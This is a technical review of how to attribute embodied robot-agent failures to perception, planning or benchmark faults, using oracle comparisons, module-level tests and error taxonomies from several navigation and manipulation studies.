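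The robot came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In half of the 1,431 failures, it had come that close but usually kept moving until it ran out of actions. In another 507, it stopped in the wrong place without ever reaching the goal. In the remaining 205, it ran out of actions before reaching the goal. So the robot was mostly good at exploring but often didn't recognise that it had arrived.

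A second policy received the same images plus a short text before every action. The text, drawn from the simulator's annotations, gave the types of object in view and the distance to the goal. This policy succeeded in 89% of episodes, and all 321 of its failures were timeouts rather than stops in the wrong place. It also reached the goal more often, in 94% of episodes, partly because it did not end its search early at some other object.

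| Outcome of 3,000 episodes | Images only | Images and true text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached the goal, then stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached the goal, then ran out of actions | 536 | 139 |
| Stopped without reaching the goal | 507 | 0 |
| Ran out of actions without reaching the goal | 205 | 182 |

Liu and colleagues call this the same policy with true grounding, but their appendix explains that they trained the model twice, once with the text and once without. The policy therefore changed along with its input, so the rise from 52% to 89% is not strictly an oracle gap. The policy that read the text could simply learn to stop when the goal was in view and the distance was small, while the image-only policy had to learn what arrival looks like from the single stop at the end of each demonstration. The comparison is good evidence that the image-only policy lacked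 this information, but it doesn't show how an already trained policy would perform if given the true information.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the complete STOPWATCH system, which has two separately trained models. A perception model writes text from the camera images, and a policy uses this text and the images to choose the next action. The policy was trained on true text. At test time, Liu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and replaced the predicted text with true text in two steps, on 2,309 episodes.

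| Text given to the same policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the perception model | 69.6% |
| True distance whenever the model had correctly listed the goal | 78.6% |
| True object list and true distance | 91.6% |

The oracle gap is 22 points, much smaller than the 37-point gap between the two separately trained policies. The exploration program that produced the demonstrations succeeded in 96.1% of the same episodes, so no policy could have done much better.

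The first step gained 9 points and the second 13, which suggests that failing to recognise the goal lowered performance somewhat more than misjudging the distance. But the steps don't fully separate the two errors, because the second also supplied the distance to goals that the perception model had overlooked. The gains might also have been different if the steps had been reversed.

Liu and colleagues also checked the result by classifying the complete system's 703 failures according to the perception model's output when the outcome was decided. In 241 failures the output included a goal that was not in view, in 183 it underestimated the distance to a visible goal, and in 62 it omitted a goal in plain view. Together these make up 69% of the failures. This is close to the gain from replacing the model's output with true text, which produced 509 more successes, equal to 72% of the failures.

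The close agreement is reassuring because the two methods could easily have given different results. The classification is based on the end of each episode, so it would not count a case where the robot overlooked the goal early on and never returned to it. It also counts perception errors in episodes that might have failed even with ground-truth text.

### When the failure label is wrong

All these comparisons assume that a recorded failure is a real one. Liu and colleagues found that the standard benchmark for their task often violates this assumption. It accepted a stop only if the object's annotated name exactly matched the goal word, so a robot sent to find a couch would fail if it stopped at one that the annotators had called a sofa. Some visible objects had no annotation, and others had the wrong one.

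They merged 2,408 object names into 540 classes and checked the annotations by hand. The audit removed 23% of the 3,000 evaluation episodes, leaving 2,309 for the test with the fixed policy. They also changed the success criterion so that the goal must fill more than 5% of the image seen from where the robot should stop.

The exploration program, which has access to the true positions of the goals, succeeded in 72% of episodes under the original rules and 96% under the corrected ones, so most of its apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. Anyone analyzing failures with the original labels would have looked for causes in episodes where the robot had done nothing wrong. They would probably have classified many of these as grounding errors, since the robot had stopped at an object other than the official target.

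The corrections also widened the oracle gap from 18.7 to 22.0 points, as success with predicted text rose by about 16 points and success with true text by 19. The original rules rejected valid stops, which hid part of the benefit of good perception.

Wrong annotations can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose the robot has to find a couch, and the annotators labelled a bench as one. A robot given the ground-truth text stops at the bench, and the benchmark counts this as a success because it uses the same wrong label. A robot that relies on its camera recognises the bench, walks past it and fails. Such errors could have affected the comparison of 52% with 89%, which used all 3,000 episodes, including those that the audit rejected.

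### Adding errors to perfect perception

An oracle comparison measures task success with the robot's own perception and with perfect perception. Noise injection tests the levels in between. The engineer starts from ground truth and introduces errors of a chosen kind at a chosen rate, for example by deleting a fifth of the objects from the list. The results indicate how much a modest improvement in perception might raise the success rate.

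In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced perception with ground truth for GPT-5.2 in simulated apartments. At each step the model received a list of visible objects, and a separate call to the same model summarised its progress and predicted which room to visit next. In one condition, they randomly deleted objects from the true list. In another, a VLM named the types of object it recognised in the camera image.

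| Source of the object list | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | 74% |
| Ground truth with 20% of objects deleted | 72% |
| Ground truth with 40% of objects deleted | 64% |
| VLM | 62% |

The VLM condition still relied partly on ground truth. If the VLM reported a lamp, the simulator supplied the identity of every lamp in view. The robot also kept a true inventory of the objects in each room. With only a camera, it would probably have done worse than 62%.

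The VLM condition had the lowest success rate, lower even than the condition that deleted 40% of objects. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the difference between random and systematic errors. Random deletions are often temporary. If a robot has an independent 40% chance of missing a refrigerator each time it looks, the chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if the VLM misses the refrigerator because its door looks like a kitchen cabinet, looking again may not help.

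Systematic errors may also affect the objects that matter most. Lim and colleagues give the example of a robot that overlooks a refrigerator when its task is to fill a container, and may then go to the wrong room. A VLM can also misname an object, which adds an object to the list that isn't in the scene, whereas random deletion only removes objects. The planner processed nearly twice as much text per episode with the VLM's list as with the true one, which is consistent with long, fruitless searches.

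This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment could isolate the effect of systematic errors only if the VLM missed the same share of objects as the random condition. Lim and colleagues compare success rates without matching the number of errors, so the VLM may simply have missed more than 40% of the objects.

The sample is also very small. Lim and colleagues report 45 tasks, but every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 tasks and not 45. With 50 tasks, the four conditions produced 37, 36, 32 and 31 successes. The VLM and 40% random deletion differ by one task, as do perfect perception and 20% deletion. Neither difference supports a conclusion. In particular, the result doesn't show that the robot tolerates the loss of a fifth of the objects, since the true drop in success rate could be zero or well over 10 percentage points.

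The 12-point drop from ground truth to the VLM is a net loss of six tasks. If the two conditions had used different tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −6 to 30 points. Because they used the same tasks, the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks changed outcome in each direction. If six went from success to failure and none went the other way, a difference at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If eight were lost and two gained, the figure would be 11%. The success rates alone don't show how many tasks were lost and gained. The VLM's perception probably lowered success, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

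PRISM's main results cover 300 tasks, all with oracle perception, meaning that the robot received the correct object list. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 82.3% of them. Lim and colleagues infer from the high scores on simple, explicit instructions that grounding is not the main source of failure in this setting, but the correct object list nearly guarantees this. The results are more informative about planning. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 91.7% of tasks with explicit instructions but in 72.2% of those with only an indirect request, such as "I'm tired". Perception errors cannot explain the difference, because the object list was correct in both cases.

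### Information that no camera could supply

An oracle can give a robot information that even perfect perception could not. The simulator stores the position of every object, including those behind walls and inside drawers, and a robot given too much of this information no longer needs to search. It then succeeds more often, and the experiment overstates the benefit of better perception. True depth and segmentation for the current image, as in FILM, carry little of this risk because they cover only visible surfaces. PRISM's room inventory is riskier because it includes the contents of rooms the robot has not yet entered.

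The true text can also leak the scoring criterion. In the first STOPWATCH experiment, the text sorted distances into categories with a boundary at 0.25 m, and success required a stop within 0.25 m. The text nearly revealed the criterion, though not exactly, because the two distances use slightly different reference points. The later test with a fixed policy is less open to this objection because its smallest category was "under 0.5 m". However, the policy still received a walking distance, which the simulator calculates from its map of the home and which a single image may not reveal.

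Even without a leak, the oracle gives an upper bound on performance that no real sensor reaches. A more practical comparison replaces the oracle with the best available perception model. Liu and colleagues used such a model for the object list but supplied true distances.

| Source of the object list | Visible goals reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| STOPWATCH's perception model | 77.9% | 78.6% |
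| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 81.4% |
| Ground truth | all | 91.1% |

The true list scored 12.5 points higher than STOPWATCH's own model. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 3 points higher and took at least nine times as long per step. GPT-6 Luna missed fewer goals than STOPWATCH's model but did worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to false reports of objects that make the robot stop in the wrong place. A detector's rate of missed objects is therefore a poor predictor of the robot's success rate.

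The gap in a simulator may also differ from the gap in a real home. With Detic, the HomeRobot systems found the object in 22% to 29% of simulated episodes, but in 70% of 20 runs in a real apartment. These figures are not directly comparable, because the apartment had only three rooms and the real tests used eight types of object. Still, the difference is large enough that the simulated gap should not be used to estimate how much perception errors lower the physical robot's success rate.

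### Policies trained on clean input

A robot trained only with perfect perception may cope badly with imperfect perception, however good the detector is. The HomeRobot results show this. The learned skills found the object more often than the rule-based ones with ground-truth segmentation (66.6% against 54.1%), but less often with the Detic detector (21.7% against 28.7%). Both sets of skills used the same detector, so the detector alone can't explain why the learned skills lost 45 points and the rule-based ones lost 25.

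Yenamandra and colleagues trained the learned skills on ground-truth segmentation, so the skills were not exposed to a detector's mistakes until the test. The rule-based skills collect detections on a map as the robot moves, which the researchers think made these skills less sensitive to individual mistakes.

An extra policy would separate the two effects. Let r(a, b) be the success rate of a policy trained on input a and tested on input b. The usual oracle gap for a policy trained on true input is r(true, true) − r(true, predicted), which divides into two parts:

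r(true, true) − r(true, predicted) = [r(true, true) − r(predicted, predicted)] + [r(predicted, predicted) − r(true, predicted)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains when the policy has learned to work with imperfect perception. The second is the loss from training on one kind of input and testing on another. For example, if the three success rates were 75%, 60% and 40%, the oracle gap would be 35 points, and retraining with the same detector would remove 20 of them.

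STOPWATCH's policy was also trained on true text and then run on predicted text. A variant given only the predicted distance succeeded in 60.1% of episodes, compared with 63.6% for a policy given no text. The variant may have learned to rely on the distance because it was always correct in training, and then followed it even when it was wrong.

*Perception Matters* (Prasanna, Honerkamp et al., 2024) found that most of the object-search systems it reviewed were trained on ground truth but tested with a detector. Across ten published comparisons, the oracle gap ranged from 10 to 52 points and averaged 25.8. The paper then tested how much of such a gap could be closed without a better detector or retraining.

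In one experiment, a robot built a map from a detector's output and declared the target found when it came within 1 m of a map square with that label. When given true labels instead, it succeeded in 75.0% of episodes. When it used the detector and each new prediction overwrote the last, a single false detection at the wrong moment could end the search. The robot succeeded in 15.8% of episodes in this setup, because in 82% it falsely declared the target found.

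Prasanna and colleagues first adjusted the detector's confidence scores to better match how often it was right. They then averaged the predictions for each map square over time, giving more weight to confident ones, and let the robot declare success only when the remaining uncertainty was low. Success rose to 56.4%, and false declarations fell to 16% of episodes. These changes recovered 41 of the 59 points without altering the detector or the navigation policy.

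The false declarations are still grounding errors by the definitions used here, since the robot mistook another object for its target. But the fix changed the rule for combining evidence and deciding when to stop. An engineer who blamed the detector for the 59-point gap would have tried to replace a part that could already support more than three times as many successes.

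## Tests that score perception and planning separately

An oracle comparison requires a second run with altered input. Grading what each component produced during the original run takes less work. In the mug and dishwasher example, a grader would first check the scene description against the true scene to see whether it lists the mug in the right place, and then check the steps of the plan. Because the task doesn't have to be run again, this method also works on recordings. Researchers can also turn the stages into questions that don't require a robot.

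The grader has to decide whether to judge a plan against the perception system's description or against the actual kitchen. If the mug is on the counter but the description omits it, a plan to search the cupboards is sensible given the description but wrong for the kitchen. Marking the plan wrong would count one mistake twice, once against perception and once against planning. One way to avoid this is to test the planner alone, with a correct description. The score then measures how often the planner plans badly from good information, but not how many of the robot's failures those bad plans cause.

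### Planning from a written scene

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks from two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. The models received each scene as a list of objects, states and relations, such as is-open(cabinet1) or is-on(rag0, window3), and saw no images. The researchers divided the work into four modules and tested each by giving the model that job alone and supplying everything else from existing data or tools.

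| Module | What the model produces | How the researchers grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | A formal goal, from an instruction in English | Comparison with the correct goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | A series of intermediate states | A search program turns the states into actions, which run in the simulator |
| Action sequencing | A list of actions | The actions run in the simulator |
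| Transition modelling | The preconditions and effects of each action | Comparison with experts' definitions, and a check that a planning program can solve the task with them |

Because the simulator has a rule for every action, it can show where a plan breaks and why. Suppose a fridge has a stain, a dry rag lies on the counter and the tap is off. In BEHAVIOR, the rag must be wet before it can remove a stain, and it gets wet only in a sink with the water running. A correct plan is to pick up the rag, put it in the sink, turn on the tap, soak the rag, turn off the tap, pick up the rag and wipe the fridge. Each of these changes would produce a different type of error:

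| Error type | Change to the plan | Why it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Pick up a sponge instead of the rag | The scene contains no sponge |
| Affordance | Turn on the rag | A rag has no switch |
| Missing step | Never turn on the tap | Soaking needs running water |
| Wrong order | Turn off the tap before soaking the rag | The water has already stopped |
| Additional step | Turn on the tap twice | The tap is already on |

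A plan can also run to the end without achieving the goal, for example if the robot wipes the wrong appliance. These are the results of two models on 100 BEHAVIOR tasks.

| Plans out of 100 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the goal | 47 | 81 |
| Ran to the end | 53 | 91 |
| Missing step | 36 | 6 |
| Wrong order | 9 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 0 |
| Affordance error | 1 | 2 |
| Additional step | 0 | 3 |

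Most of GPT-4o's failures came from missing steps, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made far fewer of these errors. Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Extra steps are often harmless. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's subgoals led to an unnecessary step in 25% of tasks, yet 92% of its plans ran to the end.

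Each model in this test gets a correct list of objects, so it can't overlook a white mug on a white counter. If a model's plan uses a sponge that isn't on the list, that is a planning error by the definitions used here, even though it may look like a grounding error, because the model had the correct list and still chose an impossible step. The scores for action sequencing therefore measure only planning.

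Goal interpretation comes closer to grounding, since the model has to connect the instruction to the listed objects. For "serve a meal", every model set the goal of putting the chicken directly on the table instead of on a plate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way people talk, since we say "put the chicken on the table" and leave out the plate. The models misread the request, which would happen even with perfect perception. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks sensory input and suggest extending it to VLMs.

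### Tracing wrong answers back to perception

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BEAR*, object that *Embodied Agent Interface* divides the work by function rather than underlying ability, which they think gives little guidance on what to improve. That is a little harsh, since a high rate of missing steps does suggest checking preconditions. But a robot's developers also need to know whether its model can find the tap in an image, which a test using written scenes doesn't measure.

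BEAR, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 4,469 questions about images and videos. They cover 14 skills in five categories.

| Category | Skills | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 3 | Point to the handle of an axe |
| Bounding boxes | 3 | Draw a box around the lid of a kettle |
| Trajectory reasoning | 3 | Choose the arrow that shows how a drawer will open |
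| Spatial reasoning | 3 | Say where a cutting board is after watching a video of the room |
| Task planning | 2 | Choose the next action for preparing hot water |

A sixth category contains 35 recorded episodes from a simulator, each broken into a chain of such questions. Qi and colleagues tested 20 models. The best, GPT-5, scored 52% overall, while five human volunteers scored 89% on a subset of the questions.

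Qi and colleagues diagnosed only GPT-4o's errors. They first looked at which questions it got wrong in the recorded episodes and found that perceptual and spatial skills accounted for 88% of the failures. Then, for each of the 14 skills, they told the model to write out its reasoning and classified its wrong answers by the mistake in that reasoning. In one example, the model had to say where a journal was, mistook a poster for the journal, and then reasoned correctly about the poster's position. A perception error had caused its wrong answer to a reasoning question.

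Finally, Qi and colleagues sorted the errors from all the skills into broader types. Perception accounted for 54.8% and reasoning for 22.4%, and the rest were mixed. They conclude that poor perception is a major cause of failures that look like bad reasoning.

The overall split depends heavily on the choice of questions. For six of the 14 skills, the model only has to point at something or draw a box around it, so bad planning is unlikely to cause errors. The two planning skills are a better test of the claim. When GPT-4o chose the wrong next action, 58% of its errors came from misunderstanding an action in the video, 17% from forgetting earlier events, 17% from guesses the video didn't support, and 8% from failing to recognise an object.

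Perception dominates here only if the 58% are classed as perception errors. Qi and colleagues class a misunderstood action that way because the model detects the movement but doesn't recognise it as, say, stirring. That seems reasonable, but recognising an action also takes some inference about what the person is trying to do. If these were counted as reasoning errors, perception's share for this skill would fall to 8%.

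The labels are somewhat uncertain. Qi and colleagues do not say who assigned them, and the shares for the other planning skill, recalling the order of past actions, add up to 118%. Either some answers received two labels or the figures contain a mistake.

Asking for written reasoning also changes the answers. It raised GPT-4o's score on trajectory questions from 36% to 47% and lowered its score on pointing from 34% to 31%, so the diagnosed errors are not quite the same as those behind the main scores. In 20% of the errors about the path of a human hand, the model's reasoning was consistent, and sometimes identified the right target, but the model then chose an answer that contradicted it.

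Improving perception and checking whether scores rise would provide stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues built BEAR-Agent, which lets a model call an object detector, a depth estimator and a tool that extends an arrow to show where it leads. BEAR-Agent raised GPT-5's score by 9 points, with the largest gains in pointing, bounding boxes and trajectories. It also improved performance by about 20% on simulated tabletop tasks, where it helped an existing robot system choose where to grasp and place objects.

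These gains fit the diagnosis, but BEAR-Agent also helps with memory and reasoning by supplying facts about how objects move, such as which way to turn a handle, and a notebook for past events. A version with only the detector and the depth estimator would have tested the claim about perception more directly.

### Successful movements with the wrong name

BEAR's diagnosis relies on what a model writes about a scene. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check how closely such text matches what the model does. They reconstructed outdoor and indoor scenes from video, inserted obstacles such as traffic cones and overhanging branches, and asked models to guide five kinds of user past them. The model outputs a series of movements for a drone or a four-legged robot, and writes guidance for a humanoid robot, a blind person or a wheelchair user.

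For 1,931 test routes, Hu and colleagues cross-tabulated whether the model's written output named the right category of obstacle and whether its movements succeeded. Success means ending within 30 cm of the goal and staying at least 30 cm from the obstacle throughout. The action totals match the success rates reported for the drone, so these results are evidently for the drone. The last two columns below are calculated from the other four.

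| Model | Right name, success (%) | Right name, failure (%) | Wrong name, success (%) | Wrong name, failure (%) | Success rate if name right (%) | Success rate if name wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 58.7 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 23.3 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 12.8 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 57 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 64 | 61 |
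| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 68 | 61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 59 | 54 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 9.7 | 24.1 | 61.4 | 33 | 28 |

Llama-3.2-11B succeeded on 24.6% of routes, and on about four-fifths of those it had misnamed the obstacle. Every other model also had more successes with a wrong name than with a right one. Success rates were hardly higher when the name was right, ranging from 7 points higher for InternVL3.5-8B to 4 points lower for Llama-3.2-11B. If correct naming were a good measure of the perception the drone needs, the gap should be much larger.

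This is largely because the drone usually didn't need to perceive the obstacle. It flies at a fixed height above pedestrians, and the obstacle was irrelevant to it on 1,371 of the routes (71%). Llama-3.2-11B had roughly 477 successes in total. About 435 were on these routes, a success rate of 31.7%, which leaves only about 42 on the 560 routes where the obstacle mattered. It gave a wrong name in about 388 of its successes, so at least 346 of those, or nearly nine in ten, were on routes where the drone could ignore the obstacle.

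A model could also avoid an obstacle without recognising it in the images. Hu and colleagues build the drone's prompt from information that includes the obstacle's coordinates and the side on which to pass. The model probably names the obstacle in a separate answer, because the models write guidance for the humanoid and for blind and wheelchair users but output only movements for the drone. That answer may therefore not describe what produced the drone's movement.

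A wrong name is weak evidence that a model failed to see something. The model may have seen an object in the way and misnamed it, steered by the coordinates, or flown over an obstacle it never noticed. Getting the name right is also weak evidence of good grounding, because a model that writes "traffic cone" may still misjudge where the cone is, which is a grounding error. Similarly, when a robot stops early and writes that the mug is in the rack, the sentence suggests a grounding error but does not establish one.

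The naming scores are also in some doubt because the paper reports two different ranges. In the table, the models named the right category on 15% to 45% of routes, but an appendix reports that models matched the obstacle's category in 61% to 75% of cases. Hu and colleagues conclude in the appendix that obstacle perception is not the limiting factor. The two checks may have used different rules for a match. A strict rule could reject "barrier" for a barricade, much as the navigation benchmark in the previous section rejected a sofa when the goal was a couch.

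Hu and colleagues warn against treating the four cells as causes. When the name is right but the movement fails, the model may still have misjudged the obstacle's position or failed to adapt to the kind of user, so the failure need not lie in choosing the action. The share of cases where both are wrong limits how much perception could explain, but it doesn't show what caused them. Hu and colleagues call the cells "operational outcome categories", but their own caption wrongly describes a right name followed by a failed movement as "pure planning failure".

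A more informative version of the test would use only the 560 routes where the obstacle matters and leave the obstacle's coordinates out of the prompt. It would also ask the model for the obstacle's position, not just its name, in the same answer as the movements. If correct positions were then strongly correlated with successful movements, that would be some evidence that the stated position reflects what the model used to plan them.

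### Whether separate scores predict the whole

Separate scores would be most useful if they predicted how well the complete system works. Li and colleagues tested this by connecting two of their modules. Each model translated the English instruction into a formal goal, then planned how to reach that goal instead of being given the correct one.

| BEHAVIOR tasks achieved out of 100 | Correct goal supplied | Model's own goal |
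|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 27 | 26 |
| Command R+ | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 0 |

All 15 models in this comparison did worse with their own goals, losing between 1 and 12 tasks. The six best planners kept the same order, so the separate planning score was a good guide for choosing among strong models. It predicted the success rates of weaker models poorly. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Command R+ had the same planning score, but one lost 1 task and the other lost 12.

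Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 60% on goal interpretation alone and Command R+ scored 51%. That gap is in the right direction, but it would not predict such a difference. The scores measure how much of each goal is correct, while the effect of a mistake depends on which part is wrong. An unnecessary condition, such as leaving the freezer open, may add only one step, whereas a wrong object can make the whole task fail.

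Checking only whether the plans ran would have hidden the problem. GPT-4o's plans ran to the end in 55 tasks when it used its own goals and in 53 when it used the correct ones, but more of the plans based on its own goals achieved the wrong thing.

BEAR's separate skill scores err in the opposite direction and predict far too little success. In one recorded episode, the robot has to put an apple in the sink. The six questions, listed here with GPT-4o's separate score on each corresponding skill, ask about the next action (46%), where the sink is in the room (61%), how to get there (33%), its direction from the robot (31%), its position in the image (41%) and the path of the apple (31%). If the answers were independent, GPT-4o would get all six right about 0.4% of the time. Qi and colleagues count an episode as a success only if every answer is correct, and GPT-4o still succeeded in 11 of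 the 35 episodes, or 31%.

If the six answers were independent, a model would need to get each one right about 82% of the time to reach 31%. The episodes' questions are probably much easier than the main test's. In a sample episode from the conference summary, *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis*, the model points to the sink by choosing among coloured dots, whereas the main test requires exact coordinates. Correct answers may also cluster, since a model that interprets a scene well is likely to get several questions about it right. Either way, multiplying the skill scores would be badly misleading.

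The recorded episodes also keep the stages from interacting. If the model chooses the wrong route to the sink, the next question still shows the view from the right one. A real robot would have to deal with the situation its mistake created, but it could also look around and recover, so the score could overestimate or underestimate how well the robot would do.

Errors can also cancel out, in which case testing the parts separately makes a system look worse than it is. Li and colleagues found an example in the transition-modelling module. In VirtualHome, an agent must plug in an appliance before switching it on, and the correct definition of plugging in covers appliances with either a plug or a switch. GPT-4o's definition covered only those with a plug, but its definition of switching on omitted the requirement to plug the appliance in first. The planning program therefore found a plan without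 using the faulty definition of plugging in. If an engineer corrected only the definition of switching on, the program would find no plan, because it would have to plug in an appliance that the other definition excludes.

Li and colleagues also tested the definitions one at a time, placing a language model's version among otherwise correct ones. With the model's definition of plugging in, the program could solve only 9% of tasks in two categories, object states and what objects can be used for. With GPT-4o's complete set of definitions, it solved 72% and 64% of the tasks in those categories. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues do not name the model in the one-at-a-time test, but the difference is large and would be expected if errors in the definitions often cancel each other out.

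An engineer can detect some of these interactions by scoring the planner twice, once with a true description of the scene and once with the robot's own description. If the planner often succeeds despite a faulty description, it is compensating for perception errors, perhaps by checking again before it acts. If it does much worse than the separate perception and planning scores suggest, perception is failing on details that the plan needs. The same applies to safety benchmarks that score hazard recognition and planning separately.

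Two scores for the planner would still not measure control. One physical robot failed four of ten tasks although all its plans succeeded. Someone has to examine such failures to find out what went wrong.

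## Error taxonomies applied to failed episodes

The log of a failed episode usually holds camera images, the model's written output, the commands sent to the robot and the response to each. To turn such logs into a claim like "30% of failures were grounding errors", researchers have to choose which failures to read, define categories, decide how to label episodes with several errors, and choose who assigns the labels. Each choice can change the percentage substantially, even if the robot stays the same.

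### How a log becomes a percentage

Reading logs is slow, so a team may read only a sample. Suppose a robot fails 100 kitchen tasks and 20 bathroom tasks, and an engineer reads ten failures of each kind. Two of the kitchen failures and eight of the bathroom failures are grounding errors. Grounding errors make up half the sample, but kitchen failures are five times as common as bathroom failures, so the best estimate of the grounding share across all 120 failures is (100 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8) / 120, or 30%.

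If an error taxonomy has no category for faulty tasks or simulator bugs, the labeller has to put the failures they cause under perception or planning. When an episode contains several errors, the label also depends on the rule for choosing between them. If a robot misidentifies an object early on and later runs out of time, the failure is a grounding error under a first-error rule but a timeout under a rule based on the last event.

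To check the labels, two people can classify the same failures independently. Their raw agreement rate is misleading when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose each of them reads the same 100 failures and calls 10 of them grounding errors and 90 planning errors. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of the failures. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

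κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two labellers agree on 88 of the 100 failures, κ is only (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. They agree on 4 of the 16 failures that at least one of them called a grounding error.

Small categories also suffer most from labelling mistakes. If p is the true share of grounding errors, s the fraction of them that the labeller recognises, and f the fraction of other failures that the labeller wrongly calls grounding errors, then the reported share is

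s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true share of 50% changes only slightly, to 47.5%, but a true share of 4% more than doubles, to 8.4%.

### 110 failures by GPT-4o

Yang and colleagues analysed 110 failed episodes in which OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled simulated robots. They took ten failures from each of 11 groups of tasks, six involving household tasks and five involving manipulation with a robot arm. The groups differ mainly in how the instruction identifies objects. Some instructions name the object, while others describe its appearance, position or use.

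| Share of failures (%) | Household | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 4 | 33 |
| Reasoning errors | 41 | 23 |
| Planning errors | 55 | 44 |

In the household tasks, GPT-4o most often left out a step (23% of failures) or attempted an impossible action (22%). It also failed to learn from earlier mistakes (17%) and stopped too soon (13%). In manipulation, two-thirds of the perception errors were wrong recognition, in which the model mistook one object or attribute for another.

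The three categories follow the stages of the model's written output. Mistakes in its description of the image count as perception errors, mistakes in its reflection or reasoning as reasoning errors, and mistakes in the plan or final commands as planning errors. In describing this analysis, Yang and colleagues do not say who assigned the labels, how they treated episodes with several mistakes, or how often labellers agreed.

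Taking ten failures from every group gives the smaller groups too much weight. GPT-4o failed 131 household tasks, of which 27 described an object by its appearance and only 16 had long, cluttered instructions. The effect here is small. The 4% must be two or three of the 60 household episodes. If it was two, and both came from the appearance group, weighting the groups by size would raise the share from 3.3% to about 4.1%. The 33% for manipulation is slightly puzzling, because shares of 50 episodes should be multiples of 2%. Some episodes may have received more than one label.

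A sample of 50 or 60 failures also leaves room for chance. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p in a sample of n failures:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Perception errors accounted for two of 60 household failures (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 33% of 50 manipulation failures (22% to 47%). The intervals do not overlap, so sampling variation does not explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

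### Why a bad gripper pose counts as a planning error

Planning errors were the largest category in manipulation, mainly because GPT-4o often specified the wrong pose for the gripper. The model writes seven numbers for each movement: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one to open or close it. Software then works out how to move the arm to that pose, so a wrong number counts as a planning error.

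The label is fairly reasonable for positions. The prompt already lists the coordinates of every object on the table, so the model does not have to judge depth from the image. If it releases a block too high above a container, it had the right information and used it badly. But the coordinates do not show which way an object is turned, so a model that misjudges the angle from the image has made a grounding error, even though the mistake first becomes visible in the command. In a modular robot with a separate program for choosing grasps, an engineer would probably call the same mistake a control error.

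The same problem occurs in navigation. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4o taking three steps towards a target instead of two and call this a planning error, although they also say its distance estimates were often wrong. The 44% of manipulation failures attributed to planning is therefore best read as the share in which the error became visible in the commands, and an unknown share of those failures began with a misreading of the scene.

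### Taking the images away

Both labels and experiments on the model's input provide evidence about perception. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images, giving it only the text of the prompt and the feedback.

| GPT-4o's success rate (%) | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (EB-ALFRED) | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| Household tasks (EB-Habitat) | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 |
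| Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 |

The error analysis used the EB-ALFRED tasks. GPT-4o completed 169 of 300 with images and 174 without, which is consistent with the 4% figure for perception errors. The prompt lists every command the robot can carry out, including the names of the objects in the scene. The command "find an apple" takes the robot straight to an apple, so the simulator locates the object. The simulator also reports in words when a command fails and possibly why. On 50 basic tasks, removing this feedback lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points, while removing the images lowered it by 2.

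However, the test shows only that GPT-4o gained nothing from its images, and better vision might still help. Tasks in the appearance group should depend on sight, since they have instructions such as putting a knife in a blue container on the black table. GPT-4o succeeded in 46% of these tasks with images and 52% without, so it was apparently getting little from the images even where it needed them. If a model that gets little from its images picks the wrong container, it has made a grounding error by the definitions used here. A labeller who looks for mistakes in the model's description of the image could easily miss this error, because the description may be accurate but leave out the colour.

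For manipulation, the results agree better with the labels. Without images, GPT-4o lost 29 of its 66 successes, and it probably kept the others because the coordinates were still in the text. Yang and colleagues also removed the numbered boxes that a detector draws around the objects. On 48 basic tasks, GPT-4o's successes fell from 19 to 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 18 to 14. GPT-4o's drop is 12.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero (−6 to 31 points) if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Both models did worse, which is weak evidence that the drop is real. The boxes solve only part of the grounding problem, because the model still has to work out which one contains the star it is supposed to pick up.

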